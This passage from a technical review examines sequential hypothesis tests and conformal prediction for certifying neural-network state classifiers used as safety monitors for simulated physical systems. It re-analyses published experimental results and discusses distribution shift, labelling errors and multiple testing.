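None of the true rates in the 2014 comparison is close to the accuracy of a good classifier. *Precision and Decisiveness as Goals* (2026) also uses lower rates, from 0.5 to 0.8, in simulating 5,000 sequences of up to 1,500 trials to compare other stopping rules. The difference matters because successes and failures move the SPRT's ratio equally at a level of 0.5, while in the worked example one error outweighs about 345 correct answers. Exact calculation covers these high rates for the SPRT, but comparing all seven tests near 99.7% would take new simulations.

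For much rarer errors, even drawing enough ordinary samples becomes impractical, so engineers use importance sampling, which makes rare events more common in the simulation and corrects for this with weights. *Hypothesis testing for rare-event simulation* points out that the weighted results are no longer the zeros and ones that the common tests assume.

The number of runs also limits the evidence. With 1,000 runs, an observed error rate of 5% has a margin of about 1.4 percentage points, so the simulation could not distinguish a test that meets its 5% bound from one with a 6% error rate. A test with no wrong verdicts in 1,000 runs could still have an error rate of 0.3%. Wald's inequalities are better evidence that the bounds hold, while the simulations are useful for finding programming mistakes and comparing how many samples the tests need. For example, an earlier study found Gauss-SSP less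 reliable in one program than the SPRT in another. Reijsbergen and colleagues saw no such difference in their own code, which suggests the difference came from the software, not the test.

Finally, simulated coin flips are independent and always scored correctly, so they can't show how the tests behave when some of a classifier's test samples are mislabeled or its errors are correlated. For example, a classifier tends to be right or wrong together on samples from consecutive moments of the same run.

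## Experiments on trained state classifiers

Phan and colleagues ran Wald's test on trained classifiers 126 times in 2017 and 48 times in 2018. The experiments show how many samples the test takes on real classifiers, and readers can check the reported counts against the formula. The experiments can't show how often the verdicts are right, because the classifiers' true rates are unknown.

### The systems, the labels and the classifiers

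The 2017 study covers state classifiers for the pendulum, the nerve cell and a quadcopter, and the 2018 study adds a cruise controller.

| System | Unsafe state | Time limit | Variables | Positive states in the 2017 test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Leans more than 45 degrees | 5 | 2 | 12.5% |
| Nerve cell | Voltage falls below its resting range | 20 | 2 | 54.7% |
| Quadcopter | Altitude reaches zero | 15 | 7 | 72.2% |
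| Cruise controller | Speed is at least 1 m/s below the reference speed | 10 | 3 | – |

The share of positive states, given in the last column, affects how strict a limit on false negatives is. A limit of 0.2% of all states allows false negatives on 1.6% of the positive states for the pendulum, but only 0.28% for the quadcopter.

The first three systems are deterministic, so a simulator can label a state by running the model from it until the time limit. The cruise controller's model allows several continuations from the same state, so one safe run does not prove that the others are safe. For models like this, Phan and colleagues used dReal, a solver that can prove statements about all trajectories. It first tries to prove that no trajectory from the state reaches an unsafe state, which would make the starting state negative. If that fails, it tries to prove that the starting state is positive.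 Both attempts can be inconclusive because dReal works to a limited precision, but this never happened in the experiments.

In 2018 they also ran the models backwards from unsafe states. Any safe state that such a path reaches within the time limit is positive, so they could generate as many positive samples as they wanted. Labeling therefore takes only computing time, which suits a sequential test.

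Both studies compare these classifiers:

- a deep network with three hidden layers of ten neurons, in a sigmoid and a ReLU version (two formulas for turning a neuron's input into its output)
- a shallow network with one hidden layer of 20 neurons
- a support vector machine, which separates the classes with as wide a margin as possible
- a decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the state.

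The 2017 tests add two majority-vote ensembles, one of five sigmoid networks and one of three sigmoid and two ReLU networks. The 2018 tests instead add the nearest-neighbour classifier. All the tested classifiers were trained on 20,000 samples, and training a network took at most 19 seconds.

### The 126 tests of 2017

Phan and colleagues tested seven classifiers on three systems against six requirements: accuracy of at least 99.5% and 99.8%, and false negatives and false positives each of at most 0.5% and 0.2%. They set α = β = 1% and δ = 0.1 percentage points, and recorded a test as undecided if it had no verdict after 50,000 samples. The table shows how many of the six requirements each classifier passed.

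| Classifier | Nerve cell | Pendulum | Quadcopter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five sigmoid networks | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Three sigmoid and two ReLU networks | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Sigmoid deep network | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| ReLU deep network | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Shallow network | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Decision tree | 2 | 3, one undecided | 2, one undecided |
| Support vector machine | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Of the 126 tests, 88 passed, 36 failed and two were undecided. Only the ensemble of five sigmoid networks passed every test. The mixed ensemble and the single sigmoid network each missed one requirement, 99.8% accuracy on the nerve cell.

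Ten tests needed more than 10,000 samples, including the two undecided ones. According to the paper's text, 11 tests ended in under 1,000 samples, but its results table lists 12. All 12 were fails, since no test can end in a pass with so few samples.

The 126 sequential tests used about 4,600 samples each on average, or about 580,000 in total. By the normal approximation, separate fixed-sample tests with the same hypotheses and error bounds would need about 26,600 samples for each looser requirement and 10,100 for each stricter one. They would need 2.3 million samples in total, about four times as many as the sequential tests used.

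Phan and colleagues conclude that the small sample numbers make the test suitable for run-time assurance, while the monitored system is operating. This conclusion is less convincing than the saving in samples, because each sample needs a label from the simulator or solver, and the classifier's purpose is to avoid that computation at run time. A few thousand labels are easy to obtain before deployment but may take too long to obtain during operation.

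### Recovering the errors from the sample counts

The papers do not report the number of errors, but the formula gives it for a pass. Every reported sample count is a multiple of 100, which suggests that the program checked the boundaries after each batch of 100 samples. Rounding to the nearest hundred would not explain the counts. For example, a classifier with one error passes the 99.8% accuracy test at sample 2,843, which would round to 2,800, but the tables contain passes at 2,900 and none at 2,800.

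Each error delays a pass by about 203, 347 or 549 samples, depending on the required level. With checks every 100 samples, the reported counts should be:

| Errors | Accuracy 99.5%, or error rate 0.5% | Accuracy 99.7% | Accuracy 99.8%, or error rate 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,300 | 2,300 | 2,300 |
| 1 | 2,500 | 2,700 | 2,900 |
| 2 | 2,700 | 3,000 | 3,400 |
| 3 | 2,900 | 3,400 | 4,000 |
| 4 | 3,100 | 3,700 | 4,500 |
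| 5 | 3,300 | 4,100 | 5,100 |
| 10 | 4,400 | 5,800 | 7,800 |

All 88 passes in 2017 and all 22 in 2018 have a count that the formula allows. In the strictest tests, the formula allows fewer than one in five multiples of 100, so this match is very unlikely to be a coincidence and is good evidence that the program applied the pass rule correctly. The fails are a weaker check because a test can fail at almost any count, and the formula gives only the smallest number of errors that would explain the failure.

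The recovered errors also show that a classifier with a perfect test-set score can still make errors. The ensemble of five sigmoid networks correctly classified all 10,000 pendulum states in its test set, but it passed the sequential test for 99.8% accuracy after 3,400 samples, which implies that it made two errors during that test.

Different tests of the same classifier used different samples. On the quadcopter, one ensemble passed the test for at most 0.5% false positives after 3,100 samples, with four false positives. It passed the test for at most 0.2% after 3,400 samples, with two. If both tests had used the same sequence of states, the longer one would have had at least four false positives.

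The label of a state doesn't depend on the classifier, so one set of 26,600 labelled states could serve all 42 fixed-sample tests for a system. Three such sets contain about 80,000 states, far fewer than the 580,000 samples in the sequential tests. Sequential tests can share labels too, but they then need as many as the longest test uses, and on two of the three systems that test ran to 50,000. Each verdict from shared samples keeps its own error bounds, although wrong verdicts become more likely to occur together. A shared fixed sample would therefore have needed fewer labels for comparing many classifiers on one system, while the sequential test has the advantage when there is only one classifier to certify.

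### The two undecided decision trees

Both undecided tests checked whether a decision tree was at least 99.5% accurate, one on the pendulum and one on the quadcopter. On the test sets, the trees were 99.6% and 99.52% accurate.

For this requirement, the log-likelihood ratio has no drift at an accuracy of 99.507%. Testing a classifier with that accuracy takes about 26,000 samples on average, and about one in eight such tests is still running after 50,000. After 50,000 samples, a tree would have passed with 235 errors or fewer and failed with 258 or more. Each tree must therefore have made between 236 and 257 errors, so its observed accuracy was between 99.49% and 99.53%.

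That fits the quadcopter tree's test-set result closely, but the pendulum tree's less well. If the pendulum tree's true accuracy were 99.6%, fewer than one test in 500 would last this long. Its true accuracy was probably closer to 99.5%, which is still inside the 99% confidence interval from its test set (99.40% to 99.73%).

The two undecided tests give the most precise accuracy estimates in the study. They leave open only whether each tree's accuracy is slightly above or slightly below the required level.

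### Verdicts compared with confidence intervals

Phan and colleagues published 99% confidence intervals for the same classifiers, using one test set of 10,000 states per system. For 95 of the 126 requirements, the whole interval lies on one side of the required level, and the sequential verdict agrees with the interval in all 95 cases. At least some of the sequential tests used separate samples from one another, so the agreement doesn't come entirely from reusing the same data.

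In the other 31 cases, the interval contains the required level. The sequential test gave 15 passes, 14 fails and the two undecided results. The measured rate met the requirement in all 15 passes, but also in nine of the 14 fails, including two where it was exactly at the limit. The test's slight bias towards failing a classifier at the required level partly explains these nine fails, and chance probably explains much of the rest.

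For the nerve cell, chance may have decided which ensemble passed. Both ensembles had a measured accuracy of 99.82%, with the same confidence interval. In the test for 99.8%, the ensemble of five sigmoid networks passed after 15,500 samples with 24 errors, while the mixed ensemble failed after 7,100 samples with at least 18 errors. If both have a true accuracy of 99.82%, Wald's approximation gives each about a 52% chance of passing. The finding that only one classifier passed every test therefore depends on a result that could easily have been different.

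On the quadcopter, the shallow network had a slightly higher measured accuracy than the sigmoid deep network (99.85% versus 99.83%). But it failed the test for 99.8% accuracy after 13,200 samples, while the sigmoid deep network passed after 3,400.

A fixed test set of 10,000 states was therefore enough to answer three quarters of the questions. Nearly all the others were answered with the sequential tests, but many of those answers are for classifiers that are probably inside the indifference region, and such answers are not a sound basis for ranking classifiers.

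### The 48 tests of 2018

In 2018, Phan and colleagues tested six classifiers on four systems against two requirements: accuracy of at least 99.7% and false negatives of at most 0.2%. They kept the same α, β and δ. The training and test samples had equal numbers of positive and negative states. The classifiers passed 22 of the 48 tests and failed 26, and only three tests needed more than 10,000 samples.

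The table gives the accuracy verdicts, with the number of errors recovered from the formula. For fails, this is the minimum.

| Classifier | Nerve cell | Pendulum | Quadcopter | Cruise controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid deep network | Pass: 10 in 5,800 | Pass: 0 in 2,300 | Pass: 6 in 4,400 | Pass: 2 in 3,000 |
| ReLU deep network | Fail: 17 in 3,600 | Pass: 38 in 15,500 | Fail: 11 in 1,400 | Pass: 2 in 3,000 |
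| Shallow network | Fail: 9 in 700 | Fail: 15 in 2,900 | Fail: 11 in 1,500 | Fail: 17 in 3,600 |
| Support vector machine | Fail: 8 in 400 | Fail: 26 in 6,600 | Fail: 8 in 200 | Fail: 17 in 3,400 |
| Decision tree | Fail: 12 in 1,700 | Fail: 25 in 6,300 | Fail: 9 in 800 | Pass: 1 in 2,700 |
| Nearest neighbour | Fail: 8 in 300 | Fail: 89 in 28,500 | Fail: 10 in 1,000 | Fail: 17 in 3,400 |

The sigmoid deep network was the only classifier to pass all eight of its tests. Most of its passes were clear, with few errors and short runs.

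The ReLU network's pass on the pendulum was much closer. On its test set of 10,000 states, its accuracy was 99.63%, below the required level. Across the test set and the sequential test, it made 75 errors in 25,500 predictions, an accuracy of 99.71%. The pass is valid under the rules of the test, but the combined data give little reason to think that the network's accuracy is above or below 99.7%.

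More classifiers passed the false-negative test than the accuracy test. All six passed it on the pendulum, five on the cruise controller, three on the quadcopter and only the sigmoid deep network on the nerve cell. The shallow network on the pendulum shows why it helps to test both rates. It failed the accuracy test after 2,900 samples but passed the false-negative test after 2,300 without missing any positive states. Nearly all its mistakes on the test set were also false alarms, so as a safety monitor it would be a nuisance but not obviously dangerous.

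### A doubtful entry

One of the 2018 results looks like a mistake. On the cruise controller, the nearest-neighbour classifier failed the false-negative test after 2,300 samples, exactly the number at which a classifier with no false negatives would pass. Under the formula, failing at that point requires at least nine false negatives, a rate of 0.39%. The classifier's measured rate was 0.11%, with a 99% confidence interval from 0.04% to 0.23%. At a true rate of 0.11%, nine or more false negatives in 2,300 samples would occur about once in 800 attempts. Even at 0.23%, the chance would be about 9%.

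Phan and colleagues give the same verdict and sample count in the conference version and in the slides for their talk, so the entry isn't a slip in one copy of the paper.

There are two plausible explanations. The classifier may have passed without a false negative, and someone may have later recorded the wrong verdict. With a true false-negative rate of 0.11%, it would have about an 8% chance of such a pass. Or the program may have counted false positives instead of false negatives. The measured false-positive rate of 0.42% would produce nine or ten false positives in 2,300 samples.

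There is some evidence that the two error types were confused elsewhere. For the nerve cell and the quadcopter with uniformly drawn states, the 2018 paper repeats the accuracies from 2017 but swaps the false-negative and false-positive rates. For example, the support vector machine on the quadcopter has a false-negative rate of 1.98% in the 2017 paper and 0.69% in the 2018 one. The 2017 sequential tests agree with the 2017 labels, since this classifier failed the test for a false-negative rate of at most 0.5%, making at least 16 errors in 800 samples (2%). That doesn't prove the labels correct, because the same mistake could have affected both sets of results.

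However, swapping false negatives and false positives throughout can't explain the nearest-neighbour entry. On the pendulum, the same classifier passed the false-negative test with one error in 2,900 samples, which fits its measured false-negative rate of 0.04% but not its false-positive rate of 0.45%. The papers don't contain enough information to settle the question. The main result doesn't depend on the answer, because the nearest-neighbour classifier also failed the accuracy test on the cruise controller.

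Such problems are hard to resolve because the papers don't list the number of errors beside each sample count. With the error counts, a reader could check every verdict directly, including the fails.

### The two systems without a test

In the 2018 study, Phan and colleagues also trained classifiers for two harder systems, a helicopter with 29 variables and a car's powertrain. They left both out of the sequential tests because the measured results were clearly outside the required levels. With 20,000 balanced training samples, the best accuracy was 98.24% for the helicopter and 97.2% for the powertrain.

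Leaving out the 24 tests saved little work, since a classifier with 98.24% accuracy would fail the test for 99.7% after roughly 500 samples on average. The classifiers would probably have failed all 24, because every measured accuracy was below 99.6% and every measured false-negative rate was above 0.3%. In that case, including the tests would have reduced the share of passes from 22 in 48 to 22 in 72. The published share covers only systems on which the classifiers were already doing well, so it doesn't show how often a learned classifier can be expected to pass.

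Increasing the training set to a million uniformly drawn samples raised the sigmoid deep network's measured accuracy to 99.92% on the helicopter and 99.25% on the powertrain. The helicopter classifier would probably pass a sequential test for 99.7% accuracy and the powertrain classifier would almost certainly fail, but the paper reports no such test for either.

### From the whole classifier to a single prediction

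A certificate covers average accuracy over all sampled states, but a monitor has to judge the system's current state. To see how the errors were distributed, Phan and colleagues (2017) divided the state spaces of the pendulum and the nerve cell into 400 regions each and tested the sigmoid deep network on 10,000 states from every region. In most regions it made no mistakes. The errors lay along the border between positive and negative states, where a tiny change in the state can change the correct answer. In the worst regions, the lower end of the 99% confidence interval for accuracy was 96.97% for the pendulum and 95.92% for the nerve cell.

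Two authors of the 2018 study later worked on this problem with new colleagues. Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues, in *Conformal Predictions for Hybrid System State Classification*, point out that the sequential test certifies regions of states but can't measure the reliability of one prediction. They add a method called conformal prediction, which works as follows:

1. Set aside some labelled states for calibration, and score how badly the network's output fits the true label of each.
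2. For a new state, calculate the same score for both possible labels, "positive" and "negative".
3. For each label, find the share of calibration states that fit at least as badly. If the share is at or below a chosen error level, rule the label out.
4. Accept the network's prediction only if exactly one label remains.

On 30,000 test states from three systems, the networks made 44 errors, and this procedure rejected 43 of them. The procedure takes about three milliseconds per state, so it can run alongside the classifier as a monitor. Rejected predictions require a safe response, such as switching to a simpler controller.

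The guarantee is still an average. If the error level is 1%, the method rules out the true label for at most about 1% of new states overall, but possibly for a larger share of those near the border. *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti, 2023) extends the approach to noisy measurements and to systems that behave randomly. There, hypothesis testing can help to label the states of a random system, while conformal prediction provides the guarantees for the learned monitor.

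## What the guarantee assumes and where it stops

Wald's error bounds hold for independent scores that all have the same chance of being 1. The bounds don't guarantee that those scores measure the risk that matters to the user. Whether they do depends on where the states come from, who labels them, which rate the tester counts, and what happens to the classifier after the test.

### States drawn from the wrong distribution

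In 2018, Phan and colleagues ran all 48 sequential tests on balanced samples, in which half the states are positive. A running system visits some states often and others never. To approximate that distribution, they also started each model from random initial states, followed random trajectories for longer than the time limit, and recorded how often each state came up. They suggest that this "dynamics-aware" distribution may suit run-time monitoring best, but they didn't run the sequential test on samples from it.

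They did measure the accuracy of sigmoid deep networks on 10,000 visited states per system:

| System | Trained and tested on uniform states | Trained on a half-and-half mix, tested on visited states | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise controller | 99.95% | 99.14% | −0.81 |
| Powertrain | 96.68% | 100% | +3.32 |
| Helicopter | 98.49% | 98.77% | +0.28 |

For the other three systems, the difference was at most 0.1 points. The training data changed along with the test data, so isolating the effect of the test distribution would require testing one network on both distributions. But the larger differences are well above the half-width of 0.1 points. With balanced instead of uniform states, the cruise controller's accuracy fell from 99.94% to 99.35%. A network whose true accuracy is 99.35% would almost always fail the test for 99.7%, after about 1,800 samples on average.

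The simplest remedy is to run the sequential test on states drawn from the operating distribution. If the tester can sample only from another distribution, each state can be given a weight equal to how many times as likely it is in operation as in the test. If no weight exceeds W, the error rate in operation is at most W times the error rate in the test. This bound is often too weak to be useful. With W = 5, a pass that is evidence against an error rate of 0.4% in the test is evidence only against an error rate of 2% in operation.

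Rejection sampling gives a better result when the weights are known. The tester draws a state, keeps it with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight, W, and labels only the states kept. The kept states follow the operating distribution, so Wald's test applies unchanged. Each kept state takes W draws on average. In three simulated shifts in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), the largest weights were 4, 21 and 33. With weights in that range, a test that needs 7,300 labels would take about 29,000 to 241,000 draws. Discarding draws matters little when a simulator generates them, but with an existing labelled dataset it wastes labels.

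In practice, the weights are usually estimates. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that reweighting needs larger samples when some weights are large, and that errors in the weights add to the error in the estimated risk. The method in *Certify or Refuse* (2026) therefore subtracts a margin for weight error before it grants a certificate. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) bounds the extra risk without using weights. Its bound is the distance the distribution has moved times the sensitivity of the model's loss to its input. This works for a loss that changes gradually, but it doesn't carry over directly to accuracy, because a right-or-wrong score jumps at the decision boundary.

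### When the right answers change

All these corrections assume that each state keeps the same label. If the pendulum's motor weakens, a state that used to be safe may now lead to a fall. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) notes that estimating the size of such a change requires labels from the new setting.

In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared both kinds of shift using classifiers that may decline to answer. The target was at least 90% precision, the share of given answers that are correct. When out-of-scope requests rose to 30% of the traffic, the old policy's precision fell to 75.3%. Reweighting with the exact proportions restored it to 93.5%, but the classifier then answered only 45.5% of requests. When the labels themselves changed, reweighting by inputs had nothing to correct. Recalibrating with fresh labels restored precision after a 5%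 change but eliminated about half the answers. After a 10% change, the recalibrated classifier declined every request.

For state classifiers, a partial remedy is to make the changing quantity an input. Phan and colleagues did this for the nerve cell model, letting up to five of its constants vary by 50% in either direction. A network given these constants as inputs was 99.7% to 99.8% accurate with one or two constants, but only about 98% accurate with three to five. The tester can then sample the constants along with the states, so drift in a motor is treated as a change in the input distribution. This works only if the system can measure the constant while it runs.

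Otherwise the certificate needs a monitor. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) describes one that works like a gambler betting that the error rate is above a limit ε. It starts with a fortune of 1 and, after each labelled prediction, multiplies it by 1 + λ(z − ε), where z is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the bet. It raises an alarm when the fortune reaches 1/δ, where δ is now the permitted chance of a false alarm. If the error rate, conditional on everything seen so far, never exceeds ε, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most δ.

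Wald's likelihood ratio is a special case. With ε = 0.2% and λ = 1.002, an error doubles the fortune and a correct answer multiplies it by 0.998, as in the worked example. The monitor drops the lower boundary because a deployed classifier should never receive a final pass. Without that boundary, a fixed bet is slow to detect late changes. With a limit of 1% on false alarms, an error rate of 0.4% from the start triggers an alarm after about 5,900 samples on average. If 10,000 samples at 0.2% come first, the fortune has usually shrunk so much that detection takes about 13,900 samples after the change. Timans and colleagues reduce this delay by betting nothing while the observed error rate is below ε. Their method can also use only recent data, though a short window makes false alarms more likely.

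The alarm rule in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also allows for uncertainty about the original error rate. It compares a lower bound on the current average risk with an upper bound on the original risk plus a tolerance.

Monitoring still can't protect the predictions made before the alarm. In the experiments by Priye and colleagues, 2,000 labelled probes detected a 2.5% change in the labels only 11.3% of the time. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) proves that if a monitor uses only the inputs and must control false alarms for every possible original distribution, the size of its stored reference sample limits its power, however long it runs. A tester with a simulator can avoid this limit by drawing more reference states.

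### A low rate with the wrong denominator

The operating distribution causes another problem because it usually contains few positive states. If one visited state in a thousand is positive, a classifier that always answers "negative" is 99.9% accurate, and its false negatives are 0.1% of all predictions. It would almost certainly pass both requirements of the 2018 study even though it misses every dangerous state.

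The usual false-negative rate, the share of positive states that the classifier misses, reveals this immediately. To certify it, the tester labels the drawn states, discards the negative ones, and runs Wald's test on whether the classifier missed each remaining state. For the pendulum, where one state in eight is positive, the limit of 0.2% becomes 1.6%, and the hypotheses of 0.1% and 0.3% become 0.8% and 2.4%. At the lower rate, the test needs about 610 positive states on average, which take about 4,900 draws to find. The original test needs about 5,000 draws, so changing the denominator requires no extra draws if the tester also converts the limit.

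The test needs many draws because its 0.2% limit is measured over positive states only. It needs about 5,000 positive states, which takes 40,000 draws from the pendulum's uniform distribution. If only one state in a thousand were positive, it would take five million draws.

Running the model backwards from unsafe states produces positive states without the search, but it changes the distribution again. Phan and colleagues chose unsafe states uniformly and then took random reverse steps, which may not reach every positive state with equal probability. A certificate based on these samples applies to the distribution of positive states that the backward simulator produces. To certify the classifier for the operating distribution, the tester would again need to weight the samples.

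Someone relying on a monitor may care about a third rate, the share of "safe" predictions that are wrong. If false negatives are 0.2% of all predictions, this share is about 0.23% for the pendulum. It is about 0.72% for the quadcopter, where the classifier predicts "safe" for only about 28% of uniformly drawn states. Testing this rate requires labels only for states classified as safe. The same is true when testing false negatives as a share of all predictions, since a state classified as unsafe can't be a false negative. Labeling only the states classified as safe would avoid nearly three quarters of the simulator runs for the quadcopter.

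Another advantage of certifying the miss rate and the false-alarm rate separately is that neither changes if only the proportion of positive states changes, whereas accuracy can. For example, a network that misses 1.6% of positive states and raises false alarms on 0.1% of negative ones is 99.71% accurate when 12.5% of states are positive, but 99.15% accurate when half are.

### Wrong labels

The test counts disagreements with the labels, so it attributes labelling mistakes to the classifier. Suppose a random 0.1% of labels are wrong, and the tester checks the pendulum network's false negatives against the 0.2% limit. About 0.0875% of all states are then correctly classified negatives with a positive label, which the test counts as false negatives. A network with a true false-negative rate of 0.1% therefore appears to have one of nearly 0.19%.

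More dangerous mistakes are those the classifier shares. If a positive state has a negative label and the network also calls it negative, the test records a correct answer. This can easily happen when the same simulator labels the training and test states, because the network learns the simulator's mistakes. The table shows the chance of a pass by Wald's approximation:

| True false-negative rate | All labels correct | 0.1% wrong at random | 0.1% wrong, all hiding false negatives |
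|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 44% | 100% |
| 0.2% | 31% | 1.5% | 99% |
| 0.3% | 1% | 0.06% | 31% |

Random mistakes mostly hurt the developer. Shared mistakes hurt the user, raising the risk of a wrong pass at 0.3% from 1% to 31%.

The 2017 definition of a positive state allows this second kind of mistake. Phan and colleagues checked a simulated trace only at separate time steps, so a pendulum that leans too far and recovers between two steps counts as safe. In 2018 they used a solver feature that detects such cases. They also planned to label a state positive if dReal couldn't decide, which could add apparent false negatives but not hide real ones.

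If the tester knows that at most a share e of labels is wrong, the observed rate differs from the true rate by at most e. The tester can allow for this by moving both hypotheses inwards by e. With e = 0.02%, the test compares 0.12% with 0.28% instead of 0.1% with 0.3%. At the lower rate, it then takes about 7,700 samples on average instead of 5,000. With e = 0.1%, the two hypotheses meet at 0.2% and no test can separate them. Labelling error must therefore be smaller than the half-width δ. Showing this can take more work than the certification itself. To support a limit of 0.02% with a 1% risk of error, the tester would have to check about 23,000 labels against a more reliable source without finding a mistake.

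### Samples that are not independent

A tester who records states along a trajectory gets many near-copies of the same situation. In an extreme case, the states come in groups of ten, and the classifier is right or wrong on the whole group. In the worked example, the classifier then passes if it makes no errors on the first 230 groups, because the test counts 2,300 independent correct answers when there are only 230. A classifier with 99.6% accuracy passes this way about 40% of the time, although β is 1%.

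Drawing one state at random from each run avoids this. Alternatively, the tester can treat a whole run as one sample and count it as correct only if every prediction in it is correct. The certificate then covers the proportion of runs without an error, which may be closer to what the user wants to know. Phan and colleagues first estimated a distribution from all visited states and then sampled from it, which also breaks up the sequences.

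### A changed classifier needs a new test

An accuracy certificate does not carry over to a retrained network, because retraining produces a different function even if it changes only a few weights. In 2017, Phan and colleagues retrained the sigmoid deep network for the nerve cell on 31 false negatives, added over nine rounds, and then tested both versions on 10,000 fresh states. False negatives fell from 13 to 0, but false positives rose from 9 to 71. The original network had passed the sequential test for 99.5% accuracy. The retrained one was 99.29% accurate on the fresh states and would probably fail that test.

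Changing the decision threshold has the same effect. The network outputs a number between 0 and 1 and calls a state positive if that number reaches the threshold, normally 0.5. For the nerve cell in 2018, a threshold of 0.06 removed all false negatives from the test set and reduced accuracy by 0.37 percentage points, to about 99.44%. If the developer picked the threshold using the same test set, zero is also too optimistic an estimate of the false-negative rate on new states. Priye and colleagues make all such choices on one part of the data and certify on another. Before drawing the second part, they fix the model's scores, the groups to be certified, the order of the candidate thresholds and the distribution.

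If the developer keeps submitting new versions until one passes, an inadequate version can eventually pass by chance, even if each version is tested on fresh data. With a 1% chance of a wrong pass each time, 69 inadequate versions have an even chance of producing at least one certificate. The tester can limit this risk by setting the bound on the chance of a wrong pass at attempt k to β/(k(k + 1)). These bounds add up to at most β, however many attempts there are. In the worked example, an error-free classifier then needs about 2,640 samples to pass on the first attempt and 4,640 on the tenth.

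### Several claims at once

Each of the 126 tests from 2017 had error bounds of 1%. If every classifier had been outside the indifference region, the expected number of wrong verdicts would have been at most 1.26. If the tests were also independent and each had an error rate of exactly 1%, the chance of at least one wrong verdict would be 72%. The bounds don't cover classifiers inside the region, so these can add more wrong verdicts.

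The right correction depends on what the tester will claim. Suppose a classifier must pass three tests to be certified, for accuracy, false negatives and false positives. If one rate is unacceptable, the classifier can be wrongly certified only if it passes the test for that rate, which has probability at most β, so β needs no correction. The developer's risk increases, however, because a good classifier has three chances to fail. Dividing α by three keeps that risk within the original bound. In the worked example, this raises the minimum number of errors that can cause a classifier to fail from seven to nine.

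If the tester instead publishes each pass as a separate claim, the chance that at least one is false can reach 3β. The Bonferroni correction divides β by the number of claims. For three claims, the accuracy test in the worked example needs about 550 more error-free samples, an increase of 24%. For 126 claims, it needs about 2,400 more, which roughly doubles the original number. A tester could also split β unequally, with a stricter bound for false negatives and looser ones for the other rates.

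Priye and colleagues calculated how many examples are needed with this correction when a classifier's true error rate is 5% and the limit is 10%. For an 80% chance of certifying any given group, each group needs 179 examples if there is one group, 287 if there are five, 450 if there are 50 and 600 if there are 500. The number rises steeply as the true error rate nears the limit. With 50 groups, an error rate of 9% instead of 5% raises the requirement from 450 examples per group to 13,407.

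Choosing the best of several classifiers also involves multiple tests. If a tester checks six inadequate classifiers and deploys any that passes, the risk of a wrong deployment can reach 6β. Dividing β by six corrects for this, but requires about 900 more error-free samples in the worked example. It usually takes fewer samples to choose the most promising classifier on an ordinary test set and certify only that one on fresh samples, which needs no correction.

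A third option is to fix the order of the candidates beforehand, test each at the full β, and stop at the first that fails. A false claim is then possible only if the first inadequate candidate passes, so the total risk is still at most β. This suits decision thresholds, which have a natural order from cautious to permissive. Timans and colleagues warn that their guarantee covers each threshold separately over time. A user who keeps switching to whichever threshold currently looks best needs a further correction.

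### An average can hide a dangerous region

Because the errors cluster along the border between positive and negative states, a system that spends much of its time near that border will have a higher error rate than the average. If it spends 20% of its time in regions where accuracy is 97%, errors in those regions alone make its overall error rate at least 0.6%.

An adversary, or an automatic search, can look for errors directly. Phan and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly modifies a set of candidate states and keeps the best, to look for states where the network's output was furthest from the truth. On the nerve cell, the quadcopter and the helicopter, it initially found hundreds or thousands of false negatives. For the first two systems, they started from the same kind of network that had passed the sequential test for at most 0.2% false negatives. The two results are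 compatible because the states are continuous, so even a tiny region of errors contains infinitely many states, though a random draw hardly ever lands there.

Retraining on these errors reduced the number found to zero within five to ten rounds for all three systems. But for the powertrain, the search was still finding about 70 per round after 150 rounds, and false positives had risen from 0.48% to 2.89%. An unsuccessful search doesn't prove that no errors remain. The convergence proof assumes that the search always finds a false negative if one exists, which the paper describes as hard to guarantee.

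Certifying each region separately gives more local information. With 400 regions, a requirement of 99.7% and a total β of 1%, each region needs about 5,300 samples even if the classifier makes no errors, or 2.1 million altogether. Regions on the border would probably fail. Phan and colleagues suggest replacing the classifier there with a certified but slower checker. Within each region, the guarantee is still an average, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of variables.

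### What conformal prediction adds

For each possible label of a new state, conformal prediction gives the share of calibration states that fit their own labels at least as badly. In 2019, Bortolussi and colleagues used these shares to compute two numbers for each state the monitor checks. Confidence is one minus the share for the label the network rejected, so it is high when that label is implausible. Credibility is the share for the label the network chose, and a low value suggests that the state is unlike the calibration data. The monitor accepts a prediction only if both are high enough.

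In the experiments, this meant rejecting 4.78% of predictions for the nerve cell, 0.84% for the pendulum and 0.55% for the cruise controller. The chosen error levels were between 0.0167% and 0.0175%. With 6,000 calibration states, the smallest meaningful share is 1 in 6,001, or 0.0167%, so the rule rarely excludes a label unless it fits worse than every calibration example. A stricter level would require more calibration states.

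The authors chose these levels by looking at plots of the test data, with the true labels hidden. The levels separate good predictions from bad ones well on those data, but a strict guarantee requires choosing them before seeing the test data. Catching 43 of the 44 errors is therefore encouraging evidence, but a new sample would give a cleaner estimate.

The guarantee is an average over new states, both classes and possible calibration sets, so the error rate can be higher for one class or one calibration set. If 12.5% of states were positive and all the errors permitted at a level of 0.0175% fell on them, the method would exclude the true label for 0.14% of positive states. A rule that excludes labels worse than all 6,000 calibration examples has an average error rate of 0.0167%, but about one calibration set in a hundred gives a rate above 0.077%.

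A low error rate over all predictions also doesn't guarantee a low error rate among accepted ones. To estimate the rate among accepted predictions, Bortolussi and colleagues take the error level, subtract the share of states for which both labels were excluded, and divide by the share with exactly one label left. For the pendulum, they report 99.83% certainty for accepted predictions, but their formula gives at least 99.98%, so the printed value is probably missing a 9.

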